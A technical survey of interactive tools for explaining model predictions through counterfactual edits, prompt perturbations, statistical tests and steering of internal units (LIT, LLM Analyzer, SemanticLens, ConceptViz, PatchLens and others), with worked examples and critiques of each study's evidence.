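Kirchler and colleagues address the makeup problem by letting the user watch for unwanted changes. Their interface uses StyleGAN2, a face generator that builds a picture layer by layer. The user mixes the style of the original face with styles from reference faces at different layers, and the program sorts the resulting faces by the classifier's score. If a change of makeup also widens the jaw, the user can discard it and try another mixture.

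The designers used the interface to study a smile classifier. Heat maps highlighted the mouth almost entirely, as expected. In the interface, though, darker skin and hair shifted the prediction for one face towards "not smiling" and more makeup shifted it towards "smiling", with the mouth almost unchanged. In some other faces, closing an open mouth hardly lowered the smile score. These are the designers' own case studies, and they acknowledge that skin tone is hard to separate from lighting. The choice of reference faces also strongly affects what a user can discover.

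DiDAE also has a web interface, part of a software library called PEAL, where users can supply their own classifier and pictures. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator in which users switch named concepts on or off. However, the classifier is built into the generator, so the method isn't a ready-made way to examine an existing classifier.

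LeapFactual, SCE and ACE produce still pictures. So does Kelly and colleagues' method, although a doctor can choose which region it may alter. Mirror-CFE produces a sequence of pictures that can play as an animation, but its path is fixed. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) showed people counterfactuals in which the picture and prediction updated whenever they picked a different attribute, but these were mock-ups prepared in advance. At almost a minute per picture, a method like SCE would be too slow to respond this way, but DiDAE would be fast enough for a slider on small pictures.

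## Rewriting a sentence or a prompt: the Language Interpretability Tool and tools for language models

A user can adjust a picture or an income gradually with a slider, but not a sentence, because words are discrete. Even a small edit replaces, adds or removes a whole word, and it can reverse the meaning, as adding "not" does. A search like DECE's, which changes values a little at a time, therefore can't work directly on words. A language model converts each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects how the word is used, but almost every point between two embeddings corresponds to no word.

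Deleting a word is the closest equivalent to covering part of a photograph, but it often leaves an ungrammatical sentence. *Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "The patient reports trouble sleeping and intense pain in the neck." Deleting "in" leaves "intense pain the neck" at the end, and deleting "neck" leaves a sentence that stops at "in the". Such sentences are off-distribution, so the model's answer may change only because the grammar is bad. Hase and colleagues pointed out that putting a mask symbol in place of the word may be just as far off-distribution.

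### The Language Interpretability Tool

*The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) describes LIT, Google's suggested replacement for the What-If Tool, as a browser page with linked panels. The top half has a map of the dataset that places sentences with similar embeddings close together, a table of the same sentences, and an editor for a single sentence. Tabs underneath show predictions, accuracy figures and salience maps, which colour each word by its estimated importance. When the user selects a cluster on the map, the accuracy panel recalculates for that cluster. The user can also compare two models side by side, or a sentence with its edited version.

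Users can type their own edits or let a generator produce them:

- Word replacement swaps one chosen word for another throughout the dataset, such as "terrible" for "great".
- Back-translation translates a sentence into another language and back again, which usually produces a paraphrase.
- HotFlip searches for a word swap that changes the model's prediction.

The new sentences go into a staging area, where the user can correct their labels before adding them to the dataset. This step is necessary because an edit can change the correct label. Replacing "great" with "terrible" should change the model's prediction, but slightly rewording a sentence by translating it into French and back should not.

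A word can't be changed in small steps, so HotFlip uses the gradient to estimate the effect of replacing it with another word. It subtracts the old word's embedding from the new word's, multiplies each number in the result by the matching number in the gradient, and adds up the products. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, the embedding of "great" is (1.0, 0.2), and the gradient of the score for "positive review" is (2, −1).

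| Replacement for "great" | Embedding | Difference | Estimated change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | (0.8, 0.1) | (−0.2, −0.1) | −0.3 |
| long | (0.1, 0.9) | (−0.9, 0.7) | −2.5 |
| terrible | (−0.9, 0.3) | (−1.9, 0.1) | −3.9 |

One gradient is enough to rank every word in the vocabulary by its estimated effect on the score. The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly, so the program still has to run the model to check the best candidates. If "long" does flip the prediction, the result is closer to an adversarial example than an explanation, since few readers would take a long film to be a bad one.

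Tenney and colleagues first used LIT to check whether a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, could handle negation. The classifier was right about all 56 test sentences containing "not", but that might have been luck if most sentences with "not" are negative. So they edited a negative review, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie". Removing "not" made the prediction strongly positive, and changing "ultimate" to "worst" made it mildly positive. A classifier that simply counted "not" as a bad sign would have failed the second edit, so the test rules out that explanation of the perfect score. However, two edits to one sentence can't show that the classifier handles negation well in general.

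The second case study looked for gender bias in a model that identifies whom a pronoun refers to. It used sentences from Winogender, a test set in which each sentence mentions an occupation, such as a technician, and another person, such as a customer. Versions of a sentence differ only in the pronoun, so the dataset already contains the perturbations. Tenney and colleagues selected occupations in which fewer than 25% of workers are women, and sentences in which the pronoun refers to the worker. The model was right 83% of the time when the pronoun was male and 37.5% of the time when it was female. This is stronger evidence than the film review, because the same edit had a similar effect across a group of sentences.

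In a third case, a summarising model wrongly wrote that a former captain had replaced the cricketer Alastair Cook as captain. LIT retrieved the 25 most similar training examples, in which "captain" appeared 34 times and "former" 16 times. Tenney and colleagues think these examples explain the mistake, which is plausible, but nobody tested this by retraining the model without them.

In January 2026, the project's website, PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool*, listed support for classification, text generation and fill-in-the-blank models, with preliminary support for tables and images. Version 1.1.1 added GPT-2, Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral, according to PAIR's *Releases* page. These models are now old, but users can connect a newer one through their own code or a remote server. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (2024) describes a module that scores larger pieces of a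 prompt, such as a whole worked example or a reasoning step, instead of single words. Scores that rely on gradients require access to the model's internals, so they can't be computed for models that a company offers only as a web service.

Editing larger pieces of text by hand can also be revealing. *iScore* (Coscia, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for engineers whose models grade students' summaries of textbook passages. The engineers revise a summary and see how the grade changes. Removing the first sentence lowered some models' scores by up to 90%, which is hard to justify unless that sentence contained nearly all the relevant content. One engineer used the tool to raise a model's accuracy by three percentage points. The three engineers who tested the tool had also helped design it.

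### Comparing many prompts: KnowledgeVIS and PromptAid

A tool for models that write text first has to define what counts as a change in the output, because a chatbot's answer can change in every word and still mean the same thing, whereas a grade or a sentiment label either changes or stays the same.

KnowledgeVIS (Coscia and Endert, 2024), designed for BERT and similar models, avoids the difficulty by having the model predict a single word. The user writes a sentence with a blank and a list of subjects to insert elsewhere in it. The model then gives a probability for every word that could fill the blank. One view is a heat map with a row for each predicted word and a column for each version of the sentence. Another lists the most likely words for each version in parallel columns and draws lines between words that appear in more than one column. A third places each word among the versions,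 nearest to those that make it likely. Colours group words with related meanings.

Coscia and Endert tested PubMedBERT, a model trained on medical papers, on 289 versions of 15 sentences. It tended to complete sentences containing "long" with words like "expensive" and "dangerous", and those containing "short" with words like "safe" and "convenient", even when other key phrases changed. Its completions seemed to depend more on that one word than on the medical question around it.

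Six language researchers and engineers then explored the tool freely. One found that the models correctly chose singular or plural foods but predicted that cows eat meat, just as wolves do. Another varied the fruit in the proverb about an apple a day. Common Western fruits were predicted to keep away "gospel" and "wine", while durians were predicted to keep away "demons" and "plagues". The researcher suspected that durians were rare in the training data, which the tool can't confirm. Participants came up with ideas like these in the interviews, but the study didn't measure how many were right. Coscia and Endert designed the views for about ten prompts at a time.

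*PromptAid* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2023) has the more practical aim of helping people without expertise find a prompt that works. It defines change as a difference in accuracy on a classification task, such as sorting news articles into four topics. The user can replace a keyword, paraphrase the whole instruction or add worked examples. For a keyword, the program finds the 20 nearest words in a list of 10,000 and suggests the five closest and five furthest of those 20. Each prompt appears as a circle, placed higher if it is more accurate and near others with similar wording. A small plot shows estimates of whether a new keyword or a paraphrase is more likely to help next.

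In the PromptAid paper's example, a hypothetical user starts with a prompt that asks which "label" best describes an article. Changing "label" to "topic" raises the accuracy from 60% to 70%, and a paraphrase raises it to 80%. But PromptAid tests each prompt on only 20 articles, so the first gain amounts to two articles. If only those two results changed, and each change was equally likely to help or hurt, both would be improvements one time in four. Trying several words and keeping the best makes a chance gain even more likely.

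Mishra and colleagues found that adding worked examples raised accuracy by about 35% on average across their experiments, compared with 20% for paraphrases and 10% for keywords. The figure for examples is probably too high, because when the program adds more than one, it takes one from the test article's correct topic and the rest from other topics. People couldn't choose examples this way without already knowing the article's topic. With two examples, this method narrows four possible topics to two, so a model that guessed between them would be right half the time.

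Ten computer science students with little experience of language models compared PromptAid with a plain text box. They rated PromptAid as less effort and were more confident in the prompts they wrote with it. If we pair each of the ten PromptAid confidence ratings with each of the ten for the text box, the text box has the higher rating in the equivalent of only one pairing in 100. However, the study compared the students' ratings, not the accuracy of their final prompts. PromptAid also showed accuracy figures and the text box didn't, so some of the confidence may have come from seeing a percentage rather than from the suggested edits.

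### LLM Analyzer: removing phrases instead of words

LLM Analyzer, a tool by Furui Cheng, who also led the work on DECE, and colleagues, is designed to avoid broken sentences. It uses a grammar program to work out which words depend on which, then joins words that can't stand apart. In the sentence about the patient, "in the neck" becomes one unit. Both this unit and "intense" depend on "pain", so removing "pain" removes them too. The phrase therefore has five versions: nothing, "pain", "intense pain", "pain in the neck" and the full phrase. Deleting its five words in every possible combination would give 32 versions, most of them nonsense.

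Cheng and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 sentences from medicine, law, finance, textbooks and news. It produced about 46 altered versions per sentence, and a grammar checker found no new errors in 97.2% of them. Users can merge units to save time or type in replacements. A language model also suggests words, some that keep the meaning and others that change it.

To decide whether an answer has changed, the user writes a yes-or-no rule, such as whether the answer contains the name of a certain drug. The tool sends each altered prompt to the model five times and records how often the answer meets the rule. KernelSHAP then fits a linear formula to the results, much as LIME does, and gives each unit a score. A table shows the results, with a column for each unit and a row for each altered prompt. The user can group the rows by two units to compare the results when both are present, when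 only one is present and when neither is. If a simple word match isn't enough to judge an answer, the tool uses a language model to check whether it meets the rule, which adds a second possible source of error.

In the paper's fictional scenario, a trainee doctor, also named Emma, gives GPT-3.5 an exam question about a woman who is 22 weeks pregnant and has a urinary infection. The right answer is nitrofurantoin, a drug that doctors avoid near the end of pregnancy. The model usually chose nitrofurantoin when the prompt mentioned both the symptoms and the stage of pregnancy, but it did so less than half the time in 20 altered prompts that mentioned both. When Emma changed 22 weeks to 38, the model usually stopped recommending the drug, but not always. Neither the original correct answer nor a score for "at 22 weeks gestation" would have revealed this risk.

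Eight people with experience of language models spent up to 20 minutes using the tool to investigate one answer. On a five-point scale, they rated it 4.62 for exploring what-if questions, 4.38 for finding changes that would alter the answer, and 3.75 for explaining why the model answered as it did. Two participants had trouble interpreting the tool's scores. One found that removing two apparently irrelevant phrases made the model answer wrongly. Six experts also liked the tool in interviews, particularly the phrase-level edits. Cheng and colleagues did not compare the tool with another or measure how well participants understood the model afterwards. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a later tool from the same group, lets users choose which units to score.

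A user can also ask the language model which edit would have changed its answer. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) tested this on seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. All but one could consistently write an altered input, but in many cases that input did not produce the intended answer, especially in mathematics problems. The result also depended heavily on whether the earlier conversation was still in the model's context when it answered the altered question. Stronger models may do better, but a user still has to run the edited prompt in a new conversation to check whether the answer changes as intended.

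### The same prompt, different answers

A more general problem with any prompt edit is that a language model usually picks each word at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so it can answer the same prompt differently twice. Suppose a model recommends a certain drug 70% of the time. A user asks once, makes an edit that doesn't change that probability, and asks again. The two answers will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and the user may well attribute the difference to the edit.

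KnowledgeVIS avoids this objection because it reads the probabilities themselves, which are the same on every run, but it does so for only one missing word. With longer answers, a user can often switch off the randomness by making the model always pick the most likely word. This makes the test repeatable, but the user sees only one of the answers the model might give. If two words are nearly tied, a trivial edit can change which one the model picks, and this can change the rest of the answer.

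LLM Analyzer runs each prompt five times, which helps most when the model is nearly certain. If the model recommends the drug 90% of the time, fewer than one in 100 edits that have no real effect will produce two or fewer recommendations in five runs. At 70%, about one in six will. Some of Emma's 20 exceptions could be due to chance, so she would need to run those prompts again before attributing them to the missing phrases. Her conclusion about late pregnancy is safer because the model did recommend the wrong drug, even if it does so only occasionally.

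### Testing whether an edit did anything

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024), in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, treat the problem as one of statistics. Their method, distribution-based perturbation analysis, asks whether the answers to two prompts differ by more than answers to the same prompt differ from each other. It works as follows:

1. Collect the same number of answers to the original prompt and to the edited one.
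2. Convert each answer into an embedding, and score pairs of answers by the angle between their embeddings (cosine similarity). Answers that mean the same thing should score close to 1.
3. Compare two sets of scores: those between pairs of original answers, and those between original and edited answers. Rauba and colleagues measure the gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if the two sets have the same distribution.
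4. Mix all the answers together, deal them at random into two groups and measure the gap again. Repeat this many times. The p-value is roughly the share of random deals with a gap at least as large as the real one.

The original version shuffled the similarity scores in the last step. Scores that share an answer are not independent, so Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, shuffle the answers instead.

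If we simplify the scores, we can work through a small example by hand. Suppose a prompt asks how to treat a patient with high cholesterol, and the edit changes whether the patient smokes. We collect four answers to each version. A pair of answers scores 1 if both recommend the same treatment and 0 if they don't, and the gap is the absolute difference between the average scores. Eight answers can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, so we can check them all.

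| Answers before the edit | Answers after the edit | Gap | Deals with at least this gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 statins | 4 diet | 1 | 2 of 70 | 0.03 |
| 4 statins | 3 diet, 1 statins | 0.75 | 5 of 70 | 0.07 |
| 3 statins, 1 diet | 3 diet, 1 statins | 0.125 | 70 of 70 | 1 |

Only the first result passes the usual threshold of 0.05. In the last row, most answers switch from statins to diet, but the original answers vary so much that the test can't detect the change. Telling a real switch from noise would take more answers. With three answers to each prompt, there are only 20 ways to deal the six answers into two groups, so the p-value can never fall below 0.05.

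Rauba and colleagues tried the method by adding an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" to a medical question. They expected medical roles to leave the answers alone and roles such as comedian or child to change them. None of the four medical roles significantly changed the answers of GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. Of the four other roles, two changed GPT-4's answers and three changed GPT-3.5's. The 2025 paper concludes that seven smaller models lack this pattern, but one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, had the same counts as GPT-3.5. Gemma-2-9B's answers changed for three medical roles and none of the others. Of the experiment's 72 tests, 18 were positive at the 5% level, compared with the three or four expected by chance.

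The size of the gap is harder to interpret than the p-value, because a gap of 0.2 can appear even when there is no effect. For GPT-4, the gap was 0.22 for "doctor", which had no significant effect, and 0.32 for "comedian", which did. In the 2024 paper, 5% of paraphrased questions significantly changed GPT-3.5's answers, which is the rate that false alarms alone would produce, compared with 45% for the weakest model.

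A model that never changed its answers would look stable in these tests but would be useless. Rauba and colleagues therefore also compare how a model responds to edits that should make no difference, such as a change to a patient's name, and to edits that should, such as a new cholesterol level that puts the patient in a different risk group. The best model depended on how many false alarms the user would accept. Phi-3 did best with a limit of 1%, and Mistral-7B with a limit of 5%.

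The method can detect only differences that the embeddings capture. Two answers that differ by a zero in the dose might score as nearly identical, although the difference could be fatal. Rauba and colleagues also found that the results depend on the choice of embedding model, and that changes are harder to detect in longer prompts. A low p-value doesn't show what changed. A rule like LLM Analyzer's, which checks for a particular drug, is better suited to identifying the change, and a user could apply the same shuffling test to its yes-or-no results.

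Doing this for every edit in an interface would take more repeats than LLM Analyzer makes. A user who tests 46 versions of a sentence at the 5% level should expect about two false alarms. Rauba and colleagues suggest the standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests and here lowers it to about 0.001. Five answers to each prompt allow 252 deals, so no p-value can fall below 0.004 and no edit could pass. Seven answers to each prompt would be enough for a clean switch like the one in the first row of the table, but the user would have to wait for 329 answers instead of 235.

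## Turning internal units up and down: GAN Dissection and SemanticLens

An edited prompt or photograph passes through every layer of a network before it affects the answer, so the answer alone doesn't reveal which internal value caused the change. A user with access to the model can leave the input unchanged and alter one of those values directly. Researchers call this steering when the aim is to change the output in a chosen way.

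In an early example, *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to turn random numbers into realistic pictures. Because these networks produce images, the effects of changing them are easy to see. Switching off the part of the generator that draws trees makes the trees disappear from the picture.

### Units that draw trees and doors

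The layers that Bau and colleagues studied most closely have 512 units each. A unit here is a small grid of activations, one for each region of the picture. To find out what a unit does, they enlarged its grid to the size of the finished picture, marked the places where it was most active, and compared those places with the objects that a second network outlined. The score is the area where the marked places and an object overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. If a unit marks 40 pixels, a table covers 50 and they share 30, the score is 30/60, or 0.5. In a generator of dining rooms, one unit scored 0.34 for tables, even though the tables varied in colour, shape and viewpoint.

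This score shows that a unit is active where tables appear, but not that it helps draw them. To test whether it does, Bau and colleagues switched units off by setting their activations to zero, or on by setting them to a value typical of the object. Most objects depend on several units, so they searched for the 20 units with the largest combined effect on each object.

In pictures of conference rooms, switching off 20 units could remove most of the people, the curtains or the windows, depending on which 20 were chosen. Tables and chairs only shrank when their units were switched off. Bau and colleagues suspect that the generator has learned to treat chairs as an essential part of a conference room. A simpler possibility is that more than 20 units contribute to the chairs.

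In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) later switched off the 20 units that best matched trees in pictures of churches. This reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures. Walls and windows appeared where the trees had been, and the pictures looked about as realistic as before.

The same method can repair a generator. In the 2018 study, it took about ten minutes to look through the 512 units of one layer and pick out 20 that were active in visibly flawed pictures. With those units switched off, people preferred the new picture to the original 72.4% of the time. Switching off 20 random units gave 49.9%, so the improvement came from the choice of units. Bau and colleagues also built a painting program with brushes for objects such as trees, doors and domes. Painting an object turns on its 20 units in the painted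 area, and erasing turns them off.

### Why a door fits in a wall but not in the sky

Turning on the door units produces a door only in some parts of an image. When Bau and colleagues turned them on in the wall of a church, a door appeared in a size and style that suited the building. The change worked particularly well where there was already a window. In the sky or on a tree, it produced nothing.

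The later layers combine the door units with the activations around them, so the same change can have different results in different places. For example, a later neuron could add a door signal to a wall signal, subtract 10, and output zero if the result is negative. With a door signal of 8 and a wall signal of 6, its output is 4. In the sky, where the wall signal is 0, the same door signal gives an output of zero, even if the user clicks repeatedly.

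Bau and colleagues found signs of something like this when they made the same change at many positions in the fourth layer and followed it through the network. By the last layer, the effect was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. They left open the question of which calculations suppress the door. The network probably suppresses doors in the sky because its training photographs show doors in buildings and not in the sky. Someone who tested the door units only in the sky would wrongly conclude that they have nothing to do with doors.

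*NLIZE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2019), which appeared around the same time, presents a sentence-comparison tool with editable attention weights. A grid shows how strongly the model links each word of one sentence to each word of the other. Clicking a cell opens a slider, and the program rescales the rest of the row so that the weights still add up to one. In one example, replacing "pile" with "heap" in a phrase about snow changed the prediction drastically. When the user strengthened the link between "heap" and "pile", the prediction moved from "neutral" to the boundary between "neutral" and "entailment" (the second sentence follows from the first). The missing link therefore explained part of the error, but correcting it did not quite restore a clear answer.

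### SemanticLens: a slider for each component

Bau and colleagues could label many units with a single object, but neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes a slider for one neuron hard to interpret. SemanticLens, a web tool for examining image models such as CLIP, therefore uses a sparse autoencoder. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, write CLIP's representation of a picture as

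representation = a₁ × direction 1 + a₂ × direction 2 + … + constant + remainder

Each direction is a component, and its activation a is the amount of that component in the picture. The remainder is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce, so anything in it that the model relies on has no slider. To describe a component, the tool finds the text labels that best match the pictures that activate it most.

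The user picks a picture, and SemanticLens ranks the components by

attribution = activation × gradient

The gradient is how much the score for the predicted class rises per unit of activation. Attribution therefore estimates how far the score would fall if the component were absent, assuming that the score changes in a straight line. The user can test this estimate with a slider m that runs from −1 to 1 and changes the activation to

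a′ = a(1 + m)

The slider removes the component at −1, leaves it unchanged at 0, and doubles it at 1. A component with zero activation stays at zero, so the slider can't add anything the autoencoder did not detect in the picture.

In the paper's example, CLIP labels a person "nurse", and the user wonders why it didn't choose "doctor". A component described as "woman" has an activation of 3.3 and an attribution of 7.1, so each unit of activation adds about 2.15 to the score. Suppose the picture scores 30 for "nurse" and 26 for "doctor", and the component adds 7.1 to the "nurse" score and 1 to the "doctor" score.

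| Slider m | Activation of "woman" | Score for "nurse" | Score for "doctor" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 37.1 | 27.0 | nurse |
| 0 | 3.3 | 30.0 | 26.0 | nurse |
| −0.5 | 1.65 | 26.45 | 25.5 | nurse |
| −1 | 0 | 22.9 | 25.0 | doctor |

The prediction changes at about −0.66. The table is based on a linear approximation, but the model may behave differently, so SemanticLens runs the model again with the new activation. If removing a component with a high attribution hardly changes the score, the attribution was misleading.

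### Eight practitioners and two flaws

Labarta and colleagues interviewed eight machine learning researchers and engineers while they used the tool. Only one had tried steering before. Each session lasted about 40 minutes and covered two known flaws in CLIP. In the first task, a word written on the picture overrode what the picture showed. In the second, replacing a man with a woman shifted CLIP's prediction towards a lower-status job. For each task, participants first saw only the attributions and were given the sliders later.

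| Outcome | Written word | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the flaw | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Identified the component responsible | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Corrected the prediction | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Average number of attempts | 2.1 | 1.5 |

The perfect correction rate is less impressive than it looks because the tool displayed the correct label, so participants could keep moving sliders until the prediction matched it. One participant corrected the first flaw on the fourth attempt without recognising it or finding the component responsible. Labarta and colleagues also point out that both flaws were easy to see in the pictures, and one participant asked for a problem that could not be solved just by looking.

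The interviews are more informative about how people reason. Before they had sliders, two participants said they strongly trusted the explanations because they seemed plausible and consistent. Afterwards, six based their trust on how the model had responded to their changes. Three wanted further evidence, such as results on a full test set. Seven tried removing suspicious components, while only two tried strengthening helpful ones. The tool may have encouraged removal by listing the components that contributed most to the wrong answer.

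Labarta and colleagues warn against crediting steering alone for the shift in trust. All participants saw the attributions before the sliders, so by the time they could steer, they had also had more practice with the tool and the task. Giving half of them a second round without sliders could have separated the effects of steering and practice. Participants were also unsure what the sliders changed. Only one understood that the slider multiplied an activation, and four thought it adjusted the model's weights.

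### ConceptViz: the same idea for language models

*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar tool for language models and demonstrates it on Gemma 2, a small model from Google with 26 layers. Each layer has its own sparse autoencoder with 16,384 components, so finding the right component is difficult. The user types a concept, and the tool ranks the layers by how many of their components have matching descriptions. A map then groups a layer's components by meaning. After choosing a component, the user can see which words activate it, try it on new sentences and use it to steer the model.

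ConceptViz steers by addition:

new activations = old activations + strength × the component's direction

This can introduce a concept that was absent from the text, which the SemanticLens slider can't do. A negative strength pushes the activations in the opposite direction.

In one example, a user looked for a component related to plants and found one that a language model had described as responding to plants and related topics. However, one of the texts that activated it strongly used "plant" to mean a factory. The user then asked Gemma to continue a sentence about walking into a beautiful garden. Turning the component up added more plants to the continuation, while turning it down shifted the text towards the surroundings and the visitor's feelings. The user concluded that the component represents both the word and its botanical meaning. The garden test supports the botanical part, but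 because the prompt already suggested plants, it would have been useful to try a sentence about a factory too.

Twelve computer science students who had done research on language models tried ConceptViz. They gave the steering view an average of 4.58 out of 5 for letting them observe a component's effect on the output, although one said it sometimes took several attempts to learn anything. Li and colleagues did not compare ConceptViz with another tool or check whether the students' conclusions were right.

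### Side effects and components that do nothing

A change that corrects one prediction may make others worse. Three of the eight people in the SemanticLens study raised this concern, and one suggested showing a score for the model's overall performance next to the correction.

An experiment by Bau and colleagues shows why this would help. They tested how well a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene could tell ski resorts from everything else. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

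| Units removed from the last convolutional layer | Ski resorts against all other scenes | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing the 20 units almost eliminated the network's ability to recognise ski resorts and did little other damage. Removing the other 492 ruined its ability to recognise nearly everything else but lowered its score on ski resorts by less than four points, so testing only ski resorts would have missed most of the damage.

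Many components also have little effect when people steer them. Labarta and colleagues cite earlier research on CLIP in which only about 10–15% of a sparse autoencoder's components could meaningfully steer the output. SemanticLens ranks components by their attribution for the current image, which should make it easier to find one that works. But a slider that has no effect doesn't prove that the component is irrelevant, because other parts of the network may be compensating for the change.

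### A change that works by an unused route

Even when steering has the expected effect, it may not reveal how the model normally reaches its answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network that has three internal units and outputs whatever number it receives. Unit A copies the input but has no connection to the output. Unit B is connected to the output but is always zero. Unit C copies the input and passes it on, so the output normally comes entirely from Unit C.

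Now suppose the network receives 1, and a researcher tries to make it behave as if it had received 5. The researcher changes only A and B, both by the same amount, until their sum matches its value when the network receives 5.

| | Run on 1 | Run on 5 | Run on 1, after the change | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Unit B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Unit C | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
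| Output | 1 | 5 | 5 | |

The output is now 5, even though C still holds 1. The change worked by activating B, which plays no part in normal runs. The difference between the two inputs came from A and reached the output through B. From the output, the researcher might wrongly conclude that the network stores its input in the combination of A and B.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They gave it sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to somebody, which the model normally completes with "Mary". They searched one layer for a direction that would make the model favour "John" when they copied in its value from a sentence with the names in the opposite order. Copying along the direction they found cut the model's preference for "Mary", measured in log-odds, by 46.7% on average. Yet copying all of the layer's activations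 strengthened the preference by 8%, so the layer as a whole didn't carry the information that the direction appeared to carry.

They also suggest testing a direction by removing any part that, like unit A, has no connection to the output. This should make little difference if the model really uses the direction. Here, it reduced the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. They then tried a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results. That direction reversed the preference, with an effect of 140.7%, or 127.5% after the same test.

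*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes that such results are illusions. Makelov and colleagues concede that the division into three units is artificial in their tiny network. Describing its internal values with a different set of axes makes the misleading direction the one that determines the output. They think this defence is weaker in a real language model, where the new axes would have to mix values from separate parts of the network.

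*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) acknowledges the danger but argues that its method avoids it. The method chooses directions that vary as independently of one another as possible, rather than those that change the output most. It also works in the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend.

SemanticLens and ConceptViz have some of the same protection, because a sparse autoencoder learns its components by reconstructing activations and is not trained to change an answer. Removing a component is fairly safe, since most components are inactive in most pictures. Adding a large amount of one is riskier, because it can produce activations that never occur in normal use. Steering Gemma until it fills a story with plants shows that the direction can produce plants, but the model may write about gardens through a different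 mechanism when nobody is steering it.

### A clinical test with no corrections

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether steering could correct dangerous medical errors. They used 400 patient cases, and doctors had judged that 144 of them contained a hazard, such as a drug interaction or an emergency. Qwen 2.5 7B, an open language model, detected 65 of the hazards and missed 79. Basu and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the model's middle layer and found 3,695 components associated with hazards. They set the top 20 components to their average level in cases where the model had detected the hazard, then ran the model again. This corrected none of the 79 misses, and neither did doubling the level.

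The intervention didn't spoil any of the 65 correct detections either, and changing random components also had no effect. Basu and colleagues think that later layers compensated for the change. But the autoencoder may also have been poor. They trained it only on these 400 cases, and about 1,455 of its 16,384 components were active for each word or word fragment, although the method is meant to describe activations with only a few. They acknowledge that an autoencoder trained on more text might do better.

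The components may also have been the wrong ones to change. One doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A component that responded to the style of the invented cases would be associated with hazards even if it did not respond to danger. In the study's most striking result, a simple classifier using Qwen's activations ranked a random hazardous case above a random harmless one 98.2% of the time. Basu and colleagues interpret this as near-perfect internal knowledge of the hazards, but some of the accuracy could come from differences in writing style between the doctor and the patients.

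The number of misses is uncertain too. A program counted a hazard as detected only if the answer contained certain phrases, such as "call your doctor", so it missed answers that gave the same advice in the third person. With a better list of phrases, Qwen's original detections rose from 65 to 105, leaving 39 misses.

The zero applies only to the sparse autoencoder. The study also tried other steering methods, including one on Steerling-8B, a model designed to route its calculations through named medical concepts.

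| What the researchers changed | Misses corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Named concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder components in Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| A direction in Qwen's layer 22, strongest setting | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| A direction in Qwen's layer 23, strongest setting | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

In Steerling-8B, changing random concepts worked about as well as changing the relevant ones, so the 17 corrections are not evidence that the relevant concepts mattered. The two directions in Qwen are more promising. Each runs from the average activations for missed hazards to the average for detected ones. At half the strongest setting, steering with the layer 23 direction corrected ten more cases than it made wrong, while steering with a random direction made six more wrong than it corrected. However, Basu and colleagues tested both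 directions on the same cases they had calculated them from, so results on new patients could be worse.

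## Moving an internal state from one run to another: PatchLens

Activation patching takes a component's new value from another run of the model, rather than from a slider as in SemanticLens. A researcher runs the model on one input, copies one activation into a run on another input, and lets the rest of that second run continue. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) defines this as measuring how the output would have changed if one component had the value it takes on a different input. The counterfactual changes the model's internal state while the input stays the same.

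*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a web tool that lets people move an internal state between runs by dragging a cell from one grid onto another, without writing code.

### Three runs and one replaced state

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers, and every layer updates the list by adding its results to those numbers. PatchLens moves the state at one layer and one token, which is the token's list at that layer. Each state can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones, and the model predicts the next word from the last layer's state at the last token.

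The main example uses Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and takes three runs:

1. The source run processes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and the model predicts "Paris".
2. The target run processes "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the model predicts "Rome".
3. The patched run processes the Colosseum prompt again. At layer 20, the tool replaces the state at "um", the last piece of "Colosseum", with the layer-20 state at "Tower" from the source run. The model now predicts "Paris".

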